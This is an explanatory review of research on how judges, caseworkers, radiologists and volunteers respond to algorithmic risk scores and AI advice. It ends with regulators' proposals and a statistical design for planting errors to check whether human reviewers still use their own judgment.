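Many US courts use COMPAS, software that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2019 Vaccaro and Waldo recruited 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and showed them short profiles of 40 real defendants from Florida. A third of the participants saw only the profiles, a third also saw the COMPAS scores, and the rest saw the profiles and scores with a warning that the scores might be unfair to minorities. Participants rated each defendant's risk and predicted whether the person would reoffend within two years.

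Seeing the scores made no clear difference to accuracy. Participants' predictions were right 54.2% of the time without the scores, 51.0% with them, and 53.5% with the scores and the warning. COMPAS was right 65.0% of the time.

Vaccaro and Waldo then had new participants judge the same 40 defendants with altered scores. One group saw every score lowered by up to three points, and the other saw every score raised by up to three. Their average ratings were 3.88 (95% confidence interval 3.39 to 4.36) and 5.96 (5.36 to 6.56), respectively. The scores shown to the two groups differed by at most six points, so the difference of about two points in their ratings was at least 35% of that gap. Averaging over the 40 defendants, the researchers calculated a shift of 57% of the gap.

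Both results can be true, because a genuine score is often close to what people already think. Suppose someone would rate a defendant 5 without seeing a score and gives COMPAS 40% of the weight. A genuine score of 6 moves the rating only to 5.4. If the researcher changes that score to 3 or 9, the rating becomes 4.2 or 6.6. Genuine scores also raise some ratings and lower others, and a rating can move without changing a yes-or-no prediction.

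The scores probably influenced participants' yes-or-no predictions less than their ratings. COMPAS was more accurate than the participants, so if it had determined 40% of their yes-or-no predictions, their accuracy would have risen by about four percentage points. Instead it fell by three, with a margin of error of roughly four points. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes similar evidence from an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. Participants in that experiment changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice, although they may already have agreed with it in many of the other cases.

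Vaccaro and Waldo attribute the shift in ratings to anchoring, which also affects professionals. In a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, judges rolled rigged dice before sentencing a shoplifter. They gave eight months on average after a high roll and five after a low one. But a dice roll is irrelevant to the case, while COMPAS predicted reoffending better than Vaccaro and Waldo's participants did. Since the participants had no way of knowing that the scores had been altered, it was reasonable for them to move some way towards them. The COMPAS experiment shows that wrong scores change people's ratings, but not that people gave the scores too much weight.

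### Does reliance rise when the tool does better?

Also in 2019, Green and Chen tested whether people rely on a tool more when it performs well, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They did not alter the tool's scores. On Mechanical Turk, 1,156 people estimated the chance that defendants would be rearrested or miss a court date before trial, and 732 estimated the chance that borrowers would default on a loan. Each participant judged 40 people. In each setting, one group worked without the tool and five groups saw its estimates in different formats.

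Green and Chen measured reliance as

influence = (participant's estimate − estimate without the tool) / (tool's estimate − estimate without the tool)

If people without the tool estimate a defendant's risk at 30% and the tool's estimate is 50%, the tool's influence on a participant who answers 40% is 0.5. An influence of 0 means the participant ignored the tool, and 1 means they copied it.

There were ten groups, one for each of five formats in each of two settings. Reliance on the tool rose with its performance in only one group, in which people judging loans also saw an explanation of each estimate. Reliance was unrelated to performance in six groups. In the other three, all judging defendants, people relied on the tool *less* when it did better. *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) summarizes this as a failure, in all but one case, to vary reliance with the tool's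 actual performance.

This test was nearly impossible to pass. Green and Chen graded each estimate by what later happened, as 1 minus the squared error. If the tool gives a defendant a 30% risk, its estimate scores 0.51 if the defendant then violates the terms of release and 0.91 if not. Two defendants with identical profiles can produce these two grades, and no participant could have known which defendant would violate the terms. Participants also had little information that the tool lacked. The loan profiles contained exactly the seven facts that the tool used, and the defendants' profiles contained the five facts that the tool used plus race and gender. Participants could sensibly have relied on every estimate equally, which would have produced no relationship between their reliance and the grades.

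The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people miss errors they could have caught. It is better evidence that they relied on the tool too little, because its estimates were more accurate than theirs and the groups that matched it more often tended to do better.

One group learned what had happened to each person immediately after making an estimate, but this feedback didn't help. With defendants, the group did no better than people who had no tool. After the first piece of feedback, the share of its estimates that matched the tool's fell from 43% to an average of 26%, and participants answered 0% or 100% much more often. They seem to have concluded that a good forecast is a confident yes or no. People can learn a tool's error rate from feedback, but seeing outcomes one at a time can also lead them to distrust a sensible estimate of 30%.

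### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

Dutch probation workers saw the OxRec result just before entering their final judgment. Ujué Agudo, who recommended that Spanish police record their own view before seeing VioGén's assessment, has tested whether the order matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that together pointed to guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, correctly in the first two cases and incorrectly in the third.

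One group gave their own judgment, then saw the AI's answer and either confirmed or changed it. The other group responded to the AI's answer first and then gave their own judgment. In the case that the AI got wrong, 66% of the first group's own judgments were right, compared with 37% of the second group's. This is the paper's headline result, but the first group's judgments couldn't have been misled by an answer they hadn't seen yet. What each group did after seeing the wrong answer matters more in practice.

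| With the AI's wrong answer on screen | Judged first (74 people) | Saw the AI first (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right answer | 32 (43%) | 26 (34%) |
| Chose "medium" probability of guilt | 32 (43%) | 35 (46%) |
| Adopted the AI's error | 10 (14%) | 15 (20%) |

The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Judging first did not protect people much, since 49 of the 74 had the right answer before they saw the AI's answer and only 32 chose it afterwards. At least 17 people gave up a right answer, but no more than ten of them adopted the AI's error. The rest switched to "medium", so a study that counted only adopted errors would miss them.

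A larger experiment with 260 Spanish speakers used nine cases, three with wrong AI answers, and dropped the more ambiguous witness statements. Among participants who judged each case before seeing the AI's answer, 21.1% adopted at least one of the three errors, compared with 24.2% of those who saw the AI's answer first. The margin of error on that difference is about ten percentage points, so judging first could still have a modest benefit. The radiologists in Pesapane's study also followed wrong suggestions about equally often in either order.

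This experiment also shows how strongly the AI's answer pulled compared with the evidence. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100.

| Witness statements point to | Rating before seeing the AI | After a right AI answer | After a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | 18–19 | 17 | 28 |
| Guilt | 78–80 | 81 | 71 |

Reversing the AI's answer moved the ratings by about 11 points, compared with about 60 for reversing the witness statements. People mostly followed the evidence, but the AI's answer still influenced them in cases they could easily have decided alone.

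Green and Chen's results are more favourable to judging first. They tested five formats, and final estimates were most accurate in both settings when people gave their own estimate before seeing the tool's. With defendants, this format closed 60% of the gap in accuracy between unaided people and the tool, compared with 46% when people simply saw the tool's estimate alongside the profile.

Most of that improvement was already present in people's first answers, which scored 0.772, compared with 0.750 for the group without the tool. The final answers scored 0.782. People had apparently learned from the tool's estimates in earlier cases. After a few cases, the first answer no longer shows what someone would have decided without the tool, so the change from first to final answer understates the tool's total influence.

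### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, found an ethical way to vary the scores that serving officials see. They worked with a selective US university whose admissions officers see a score from 1 to 10, based on how likely the applicant would have been to get in under past decisions. The researchers trained two models that were about equally accurate but often gave the same applicant different scores. They then chose at random which model's score the officers saw, so nobody received a score that the researchers knew to be worse.

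The experiment covered 19,545 real applications. The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, and the scores differed by about two points on average. Among these applicants, the university admitted 4.4% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant (standard error 0.33). It was no more noticeable among the strongest applicants, and it didn't grow consistently when the models disagreed more.

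Admission rates nevertheless rose steadily with the displayed score, probably because the score and the officers' decisions mostly depended on the same qualities in the applicants.

But the null result doesn't rule out an effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and when only 4% of applicants get in, an extra 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The score was also easy for the officers to resist, because the university used it to help them decide which applications to read early, no cutoff depended on it, and they had essays and recommendation letters to judge from.

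The evidence on judges is less direct. The review *Man and machine* describes the first randomized field trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that rates defendants awaiting trial, in only some of them. When they saw its recommendations, they followed them 70% of the time, but seeing the assessment did not significantly change how often they misjudged who would reoffend. The review takes this and similar findings as evidence against over-reliance. That conclusion is too strong, because the trial compared genuine scores with no scores. Vaccaro and Waldo also found no effect on accuracy when they made that comparison, but their altered scores still changed people's ratings.

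*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) adds that judges' responsiveness to a tool depends partly on the design of the experiment. For example, judges who see scores in some cases might apply what they learn to cases without scores, as Green and Chen's participants seem to have done. Decisions in the two sets of cases would then look more alike than they should.

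Judges respond to some recommendations. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, where a tool recommends alternatives to jail for people it rates as low risk. The recommendation made these offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Judges may have deferred to the tool, or they may have welcomed official support for a lenient sentence they already favoured.

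### Following advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow a tool selectively, accepting advice that confirms what they already believe about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this in the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence, and the researchers varied whether the prediction supposedly came from an algorithm or a human expert.

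In an experiment with 605 citizens, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The same was true in a second experiment with 904 citizens, but those participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This effect did not differ significantly between predictions from the algorithm and those from the expert. When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, they again found no greater inclination to follow the algorithm, and they found no effect of the teacher's ethnicity. They suggest that a recent scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm.

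Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias, meaning that people were no more willing to follow an algorithm than a human adviser. Their test would also show no difference if people followed both too readily, as the doctors in Gaube's study did when they accepted wrong advice whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

Green and Chen found a similar bias among their American volunteers. When the tool's estimate was higher than people's own, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. The difference was only 0.07 among participants who judged first, which may be the best reason to use that procedure. But these figures compare different defendants, whose cases may have differed in other ways. Lee and colleagues cite some evidence of the same pattern among serving judges. In Albright's study of a bail reform in Kentucky, judges overrode lenient recommendations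 more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

The advice can also be biased. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or one that discriminated. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Yet according to EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the European Commission, they largely ignored the advice. Both findings can hold, since people can give advice little weight whether it is good or bad. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, so some of the advice must have had an effect.

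EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Even attentive professionals may have had little chance of preventing it. A fair system also rejects some women, so a single rejection looks normal, and the bias can be seen only by comparing many applicants.

### From volunteers to officials

Green and Chen warn that experiments on Mechanical Turk are no substitute for studying tools in the settings where people use them. Agudo and colleagues are less concerned about using lay participants, and cite earlier research in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike. How well the results apply to officials probably depends on what their job has in common with the experiment.

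Volunteers usually know very little about the case. A participant who has read five facts about a defendant has little other information to weigh against a score, so the score should influence them more than it would an admissions officer with a full application. Lee and colleagues' result is consistent with this. But an official with 100 open cases and no time to read the files is in much the same position as the volunteer, whatever their training.

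The effect of low stakes is harder to predict. Green and Chen paid a bonus of up to $2 for accurate estimates, and no volunteer had to answer to a supervisor or a newspaper. Real responsibility might make people check more carefully, but it might also make them follow a score they disbelieve, as may have happened with Bernstein's radiologists. Hypothetical cases raise a different problem in studies of discrimination. The Dutch civil servants knew that no teacher's job depended on their answers, and some may have answered as they thought a fair official should. Their result doesn't establish that they would be equally even-handed on a busy day at work.

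Short experiments also can't show what happens after years of using a tool. People might grow complacent, but the review *Man and machine* cites work by Stevenson and Doleac in which a tool's recommendations influenced Virginia's judges less over time.

The type of answer may matter as much as who gives it. Vaccaro and Waldo's volunteers changed their ratings on a ten-point scale but apparently few of their yes-or-no predictions. Among professionals, Maryland judges gave different sentence lengths when recommendations were miscalculated, while admissions officers, who had to accept or reject each applicant, hardly responded to the score. These studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. But it is a reason to be careful with experiments that ask volunteers for a percentage when the officials they stand in for must decide whether to release someone.

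## How workers notice, explain away or miss a tool's errors

Records of decisions show whether an official followed a score, but seldom why. Two officials may both close a case despite its score of 19, one because the score counts a father who is in jail, and the other because the office has no staff to spare. To learn their reasons, researchers have to listen to officials at work or ask them. In most studies of this kind, nobody knew which of the tool's outputs were wrong, so the studies show how people treat outputs that surprise them, which is not quite the same as how they treat errors.

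### Caseworkers discussing scores aloud

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Wildeman and colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 of these meetings, which covered 207 reports. The county was running a randomized trial of a new risk tool, so only some teams could see its score. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Teams with access discussed the family's history and the new report, reached a view, and then looked up the score.

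When the score matched the team's own view, workers moved on with remarks such as "sounds about right", and nobody in the transcripts questioned it. An error that supported the team's decision would therefore probably have gone unnoticed.

Teams mostly disregarded middling scores. One worker called 12 a "very neutral number". Another team was unsure about a complicated report and didn't find its score of 8 helpful. But an 8 was fairly reassuring, because children who scored below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, compared with 35% for those who scored 20. The screen displayed these percentages, but the caseworkers discussed only the scores.

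Ignoring middling scores can protect families from some errors. If a fault turns a 17 into a 12, a team that ignores 12s will base its decision on the file, although it loses the warning that a 17 would have given. This may partly explain why Allegheny's screeners coped so well with faulty scores between 11 and 15. A fault that turns a 12 into a 19 is more dangerous because people pay attention to a 19.

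Even so, high scores changed only two decisions in the transcripts. In one case, a team was about to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable with this, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case. Neither team seems to have deferred to the score, which led them to look again at facts they already had.

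More often, a team that disagreed with the score kept its decision and looked for a fault in the tool. Workers argued that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked information about the circumstances. One worker was surprised by a score but said that "for the most part it doesn't change what I think". In another case, a team closed a neglect report that scored 19. One worker argued that the child did get soap, though only in small pieces, and had eventually made it home from school.

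Closing that case may have been right, since even among children with the highest score, about two thirds stay at home for the next two years. But the workers were guessing at how the tool worked, and some wrongly expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, although the tool didn't use them. A worker who dismisses a high score because they attribute it to an old conviction has explained away a warning based on other information.

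Wildeman and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions, and take this as further evidence that the scores rarely changed caseworkers' minds. The estimate is too imprecise to add much, because its 95% confidence interval includes both an increase of about 80% and a decrease of about 60% in the odds of investigation for a score ten points higher. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful to give reasons.

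Randomized trials are better than recorded meetings for measuring how much a score changes decisions. If a score changes one decision in 30, researchers could easily miss the effect in a few dozen meetings. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Giving supervisors access to a score increased foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others, which fits what the Colorado teams said about extreme scores.

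### What Allegheny's screeners thought the score missed

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny County hotline. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, appear to describe the same 13 people, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. The visits took place in July 2021, after the county had fixed the software fault and introduced the second version of the tool.

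The workers gave many examples of facts that the score missed or misread:

- A family scored high mainly because the tool's inputs included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child.
- Separated parents kept reporting each other to the hotline, and each report could raise the score.
- A mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool recommended closing the case, but the screener considered the allegation serious and planned to override it.
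- A family scored 20 after heavy use of public mental health services, but the child in question was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in an investigation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that screeners coped with the earlier fault because they could check the score against other information. Kawakami and colleagues see their own observations as support for this. The observations show that workers look beyond the score, but most of the examples involve facts that a correctly working tool would also miss. Only the case of the jailed father looks like a mistake in the data. A worker can be good at spotting what a tool leaves out without being able to tell when it has miscalculated.

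To notice an error, a worker needs some idea of what the score should have been. The county told staff little about the model, partly to stop them from adjusting their entries to get the score they wanted. Screeners tried to work out how the model worked by guessing scores before running the tool, and some ran it with and without a particular relative included to see how the score changed.

The screeners learned only partly correct lessons about the score. They correctly believed that repeated reports raised it. They also believed that adding people to a report raised it, but in the model a larger number of children lowered it. One screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect on the score, then added new ones to an existing case and saw the score rise.

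One supervisor had seen a score change from 14 to 7 when the tool ran again on what looked like the same information. Even someone who knew nothing about the family could find that change implausible, but it contributed to a general distrust of the tool, and the paper doesn't identify a cause. Correct scores surprised these workers so often that another surprising score gave them little reason to suspect a fault, which may also help explain why the earlier fault lasted so long.

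### Following a score to avoid trouble

Some workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they sometimes went along with a score against their own judgment. They knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often staff overrode the tool's mandatory recommendations to investigate, and one supervisor said "someone's watching". The workers didn't know of any official limit on overrides, but felt that they had made too many in some months.

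Workers also had to explain each override in writing, which the tool's designers had intended to make them think. They found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. When they did get a reply, it tended to explain why the score was right, and some gave up sending feedback. Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they once had.

A worker who has assessed the case, thinks the score is wrong and follows it to avoid questions isn't deferring in the sense used here. But the recorded decision is the same as that of a worker who never opened the file. The interviews make it more plausible that the approval rule, rather than trust in the tool, led screeners to act on some mistaken flags during the fault. If workers have already spotted the errors, training them to do so won't help much, but making overrides easier might.

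Supervisors also faced pressure to close cases. Caseworkers, who carry out the investigations and don't see the score, complained about having to look into families who seemed to be in no danger. The researchers watched one supervisor close a case that scored 13, partly to spare the caseworkers. A supervisor under this pressure may reject a correct score for reasons that have little to do with the family.

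Cheng and colleagues report that in the tool's first two years, despite the pressure to agree with it, supervisors closed the cases of 21% of the children with a mandatory recommendation. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper's analysis uses scores that the researchers obtained afterwards. If the 21% is also based on those scores, the screen showed no flag to override for some of these children.

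### Radiologists who questioned the AI and radiologists who didn't

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, compared three departments of a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months they spent more than 500 hours watching radiologists work and took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses. One department used AI to look for lung cancer on CT scans, another to look for breast cancer on mammograms, and the third to estimate the maturity of children's bones from X-rays. The radiologists formed an opinion before they looked at the AI's result. In all three departments, the result often differed from their opinion and came with no explanation.

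Only the lung radiologists regularly investigated these disagreements. They zoomed in on the spot the AI had marked, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's earlier scans. One radiologist was puzzled by three marks on spots he hadn't flagged. He checked each one, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another recognized two marks as normal parts of the bone. In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much thought.

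The researchers found no difference in attitudes that would explain this. Senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, and all three tools had good published results. But the images differed. A CT scan is a stack of thin slices that a doctor can search from several angles, while a mammogram or an ordinary X-ray gives the doctor less to re-examine. Radiologists may question an AI more when they have a good way to check its answer.

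Three departments are too few to establish this, and the tasks differed in other ways. A mark on a scan shows the doctor where to look, whereas an estimate of bone age does not. Small lung growths are also easy to miss, and the lung radiologists already worried about missing them. They worked under heavy time pressure but thought the extra minutes worthwhile, and one called the tool "mission-critical". In the other two departments, ignoring the AI may have been a sensible way for busy doctors to save time.

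The lung radiologists relaxed when the AI agreed with them, much as the Colorado caseworkers did. If neither they nor the AI found anything, they felt confident the lungs were clear. Agreement is good evidence if the two make independent mistakes, but both may miss a growth hidden behind two ribs.

In the hospital and in Colorado, people reached a view before they saw the tool's output, which gave them something to compare it with. Yet in the experiments by Agudo and Pesapane, judging first did little to stop people from adopting wrong suggestions. Noticing a conflict may help only if the person can then get better evidence. Agudo's participants could only reread the same seven witness statements, while a lung radiologist could examine the same spot in several new ways. This explanation is a guess, because Lebovitz and colleagues studied how the radiologists worked, not whether their final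 diagnoses were right. Some radiologists may have convinced themselves that the AI's mistakes were correct.

### Public defenders who hardly used the software

Some people avoid a tool's errors by not using it. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave sentence-prediction software to public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer. Simple Justice's *Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (2016) quotes what seems to be an early recruiting message for the project. The message describes a tool that would use facts such as the offence and criminal record to estimate how a case might end, to help defenders judge whether a plea bargain was good.

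The defenders used the software so little that the researchers couldn't measure its effect on sentences. The defenders had expressed strong interest in it beforehand, and tests showed that it predicted sentences more accurately than they did.

Abrams and colleagues draw three explanations from interviews, a prediction quiz and the experiment's results. Lawyers were reluctant to change how they worked because they doubted the benefit. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked information they had. The algorithm's design also raised ethical questions that could reduce trust.

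Allegheny's screeners made the same complaint about missing information, but it has a different effect when people apply it to a whole tool. A screener who knows that the father is in jail has a reason to discount one score, while a lawyer who never opens the software because it lacks information about the client loses every prediction, including the good ones. The lawyers were right that the software had less information about each client. It still predicted sentences better than they did, so their extra information didn't make up for whatever else they got wrong.

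There is little reason to connect this with algorithm aversion, in which people reject a tool after seeing it make a mistake. None of the three explanations includes a glaring error, and people who hardly use a tool have few chances to see one. The closest example in these workplace studies is Allegheny, where staff distrusted the tool after it gave inconsistent scores but had to keep running it.

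Judges in Pennsylvania who ignored a sentencing tool most often said that it wasn't particularly helpful, according to interviews described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. After public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had removed the risk scores from what judges saw. The remaining tool encouraged judges to order more information about low-risk and high-risk defendants, but none of those interviewed wanted to change how they ordered reports. Low use can therefore mean that a tool does little to help, whether or not it makes mistakes.

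### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

People don't always know why they made a decision, and they may prefer to give a respectable reason. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difficulty. They calculated that if Allegheny had investigated every child who scored 15 or more, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. In the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. When the researchers showed the workers similar figures and asked for their thoughts, many said that the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, and that they corrected for this.

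They may well have done so, but the gap had been about 11 points before the county introduced the tool, so workers who ignored the score could have produced nearly the same result. The workers were also explaining a flattering statistic they had just seen, about decisions that were at least three years old. Seven of them said they didn't base decisions on race, while five caseworkers said they took it into account to allow for biased reporting. As the paper points out, discrimination law gives people a reason to say they ignore race.

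The Colorado recordings can be used to partly check teams' stated reasons, because the teams discussed each case before they saw the score. Suppose a team rejects a score of 19 and says it did so because the father has moved out. If the team mentioned his move before looking up the score, it was probably part of their reasoning, but if they mentioned it only afterward, they may be looking for an excuse.

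This check works only when people disagree with the score out loud. A worker who says the score "sounds about right" may have thought the case through or may have had no view until the score appeared, and the transcript would look the same either way. Interviews and recordings therefore can't show how often people defer, even if researchers collect many of them.

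## Using planted errors to check human review at work

To test whether its reviewers still use their own judgment, an employer can plant errors in their ordinary work and see whether they object. The method resembles the mystery shopping that shops use to check on service, and data protection regulators in Britain and the Netherlands have both suggested it under that name.

### What regulators have suggested

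UK and EU data protection law puts extra conditions on decisions that seriously affect someone and that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Those conditions still apply if an employee merely clicks "approve". In *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. An organisation therefore needs evidence that its reviewers assess the output, which an agreement rate can't provide.

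The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for auditing AI, lists mystery shopping as an option to consider. This presumably means giving reviewers misleading information to find out whether they disagree with the AI, although the wording literally tells organisations to do this if reviewers disagree. The toolkit gives more emphasis to logging overrides and the reasons for them, and to a written test plan that sets the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable error rate. The ICO (2026) has since consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions, following a change in the law. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

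*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, suggests that organisations regularly plant misleading data or outputs and check that reviewers detect them. It also suggests giving reviewers some cases to decide without the algorithm, and adding randomly chosen people to those the algorithm has selected for investigation, so that reviewers can't assume everyone on the list belongs there. Some of the responses summarised in *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) likewise proposed mixed results and control questions to stop the work from becoming routine. The regulator published its final guidance in July 2025. A short summary, Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, mentions monitoring override rates but not planted errors, though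 such a brief summary could easily omit them.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, which include many tools for policing, courts, hiring and public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on them. The article doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers do over-rely on them. Awareness may not be enough, since ChatGPT's altered advice misled the doctors in Pakistan even though they had just taken a 20-hour course on AI.

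These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation postponed them when it came into force on 27 July. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Public bodies have longer for some systems they already use. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid considers OxRec, the Dutch probation tool with the swapped formulas, a high-risk system and expects the Act to apply to it from 2030.

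### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

The closest established practice is *threat image projection* in airport security. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots a threat presses a button. If the threat was fictional, the screener sees a message explaining this and can check the bag again without the inserted picture. A screener who misses a fictional threat also sees a message. Airports have used this method for more than twenty years, and screeners know about it.

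People tend to miss things they rarely see. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mainly changes how readily people report a target, not how well they can recognise one. Short periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay ready to report targets when they became rare again.

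Planted threats should therefore make screeners more willing to stop a bag, which would probably also lead to more needless searches. But this is an inference from laboratory work. Published comparisons of checkpoints with and without the practice are hard to find, partly because authorities keep detection rates secret.

The method also needs a lot of data. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended combining each screener's results over many images and adjusting for each image's difficulty. This is feasible for a screener who sees hundreds of bags in a shift, but much harder for a hotline worker who takes 20 calls a day.

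Threat image projection adds a fake threat to the X-ray image of a bag, but it doesn't give the screener wrong advice. When nothing on the screen indicates that the bag is safe, a miss isn't evidence of deference, because the screener may be tired or poorly trained. Some scanners do give advice, by drawing boxes around suspicious items. An airport could project a gun into the images of two sets of bags and suppress the box around it in one set. The difference in detection rates would show how much screeners rely on the boxes.

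Showing a baggage screener a fictional gun is also safer than showing a hotline worker a false score. A screener who stops the bag wastes a few minutes, and the test doesn't make the passenger's real belongings any more dangerous. A false low score could lead the hotline worker to leave a child in danger.

### Designing the check

A child welfare hotline that wants to know whether its screeners still judge the calls should start with errors that a competent screener could catch. For example, it could leave a family's three earlier reports out of the risk calculation but keep them in the file. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes other catchable errors, such as a misplaced comma that makes a payment look fraudulently large. Changing the estimated risk by a few percentage points would be pointless, because nobody could detect the change from the file.

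To confirm that an error is catchable, the hotline can give the case to several experienced staff without showing them any score. It should use the case only if nearly all of them reach a decision that contradicts the wrong suggestion. Some errors should understate the risk and others overstate it, since a screener may be good at catching only one kind.

Software then randomly assigns a wrong suggestion to some of the cases that pass this check and leaves the right one on the rest, which serve as the comparison. If a manager chose the cases instead, the planted errors might end up on harder or stranger ones.

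Planted errors must also be rare, because frequent ones change how much reviewers should trust the tool. In the earlier example of a radiologist who was right 80% of the time, the tool was right in 69% of their disagreements. If the hospital changes one suggestion in 100 from right to wrong, that figure falls only to 67%. If it changes one in ten, the tool is no more accurate than the radiologist, and each is right in half of their disagreements.

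The software has to intercept each planted case before the decision takes effect. Once the screener enters a decision, the software holds it, displays the correct score and explains the test. A colleague who hasn't seen the false score should make the real decision, because the first screener may still be anchored to it. The hotline should exclude from the test any calls that are too urgent for even a short delay. Interception also fails if screeners act before they record anything, for example by telling a caller that nobody will visit. The false score must also stay out of other records, which takes some care in systems like the Dutch one that copied OxRec's result straight into the report for the court.

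Finally, the hotline should count wrongful overrides as well as caught errors. Suppose two teams each see 20 planted errors and 20 matched cases with correct suggestions.

| | Planted errors caught | Right suggestions overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Team 2 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Team 2 overrides the tool most of the time whether it is right or wrong, so most of the team's catches probably have little to do with noticing errors. A manager who counted only catches would miss this and rate the teams equally. The reasons screeners give for overrides can also help show whether they noticed an error. For example, a screener who overrides a low score because they send an investigator on every call about a baby hasn't noticed an error in the score.

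### How many errors are enough

Twenty planted errors can be too few to distinguish a careful reviewer from a poor one. If a reviewer catches 10 of the 20, the 95% interval for their long-run catch rate runs from about 27% to 73%. A poor reviewer who catches 30% of errors in the long run would catch 10 or more in about one in 20 such tests, and a careful reviewer who catches 70% would catch 10 or fewer equally often.

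The next table shows how slowly the interval narrows. It assumes that each reviewer decides 100 cases a week, that one of those is a planted error, and that reviewers catch half of the errors.

| Planted errors | 95% interval for the catch rate | Time for one reviewer | Time for a team of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% to 73% | 5 months | 1 week |
| 40 | 34% to 66% | 9 months | 2 weeks |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 2 years | 5 weeks |
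| 400 | 45% to 55% | 8 years | 5 months |

An organisation needs roughly 40 planted errors per reviewer to have an 80% chance of distinguishing someone who catches 70% of them from someone who catches 40%. Few employers would wait the nine months this would take, and the reviewers may have changed how they work by then. Planted errors are therefore much better suited to testing a team or a way of working than to grading individuals.

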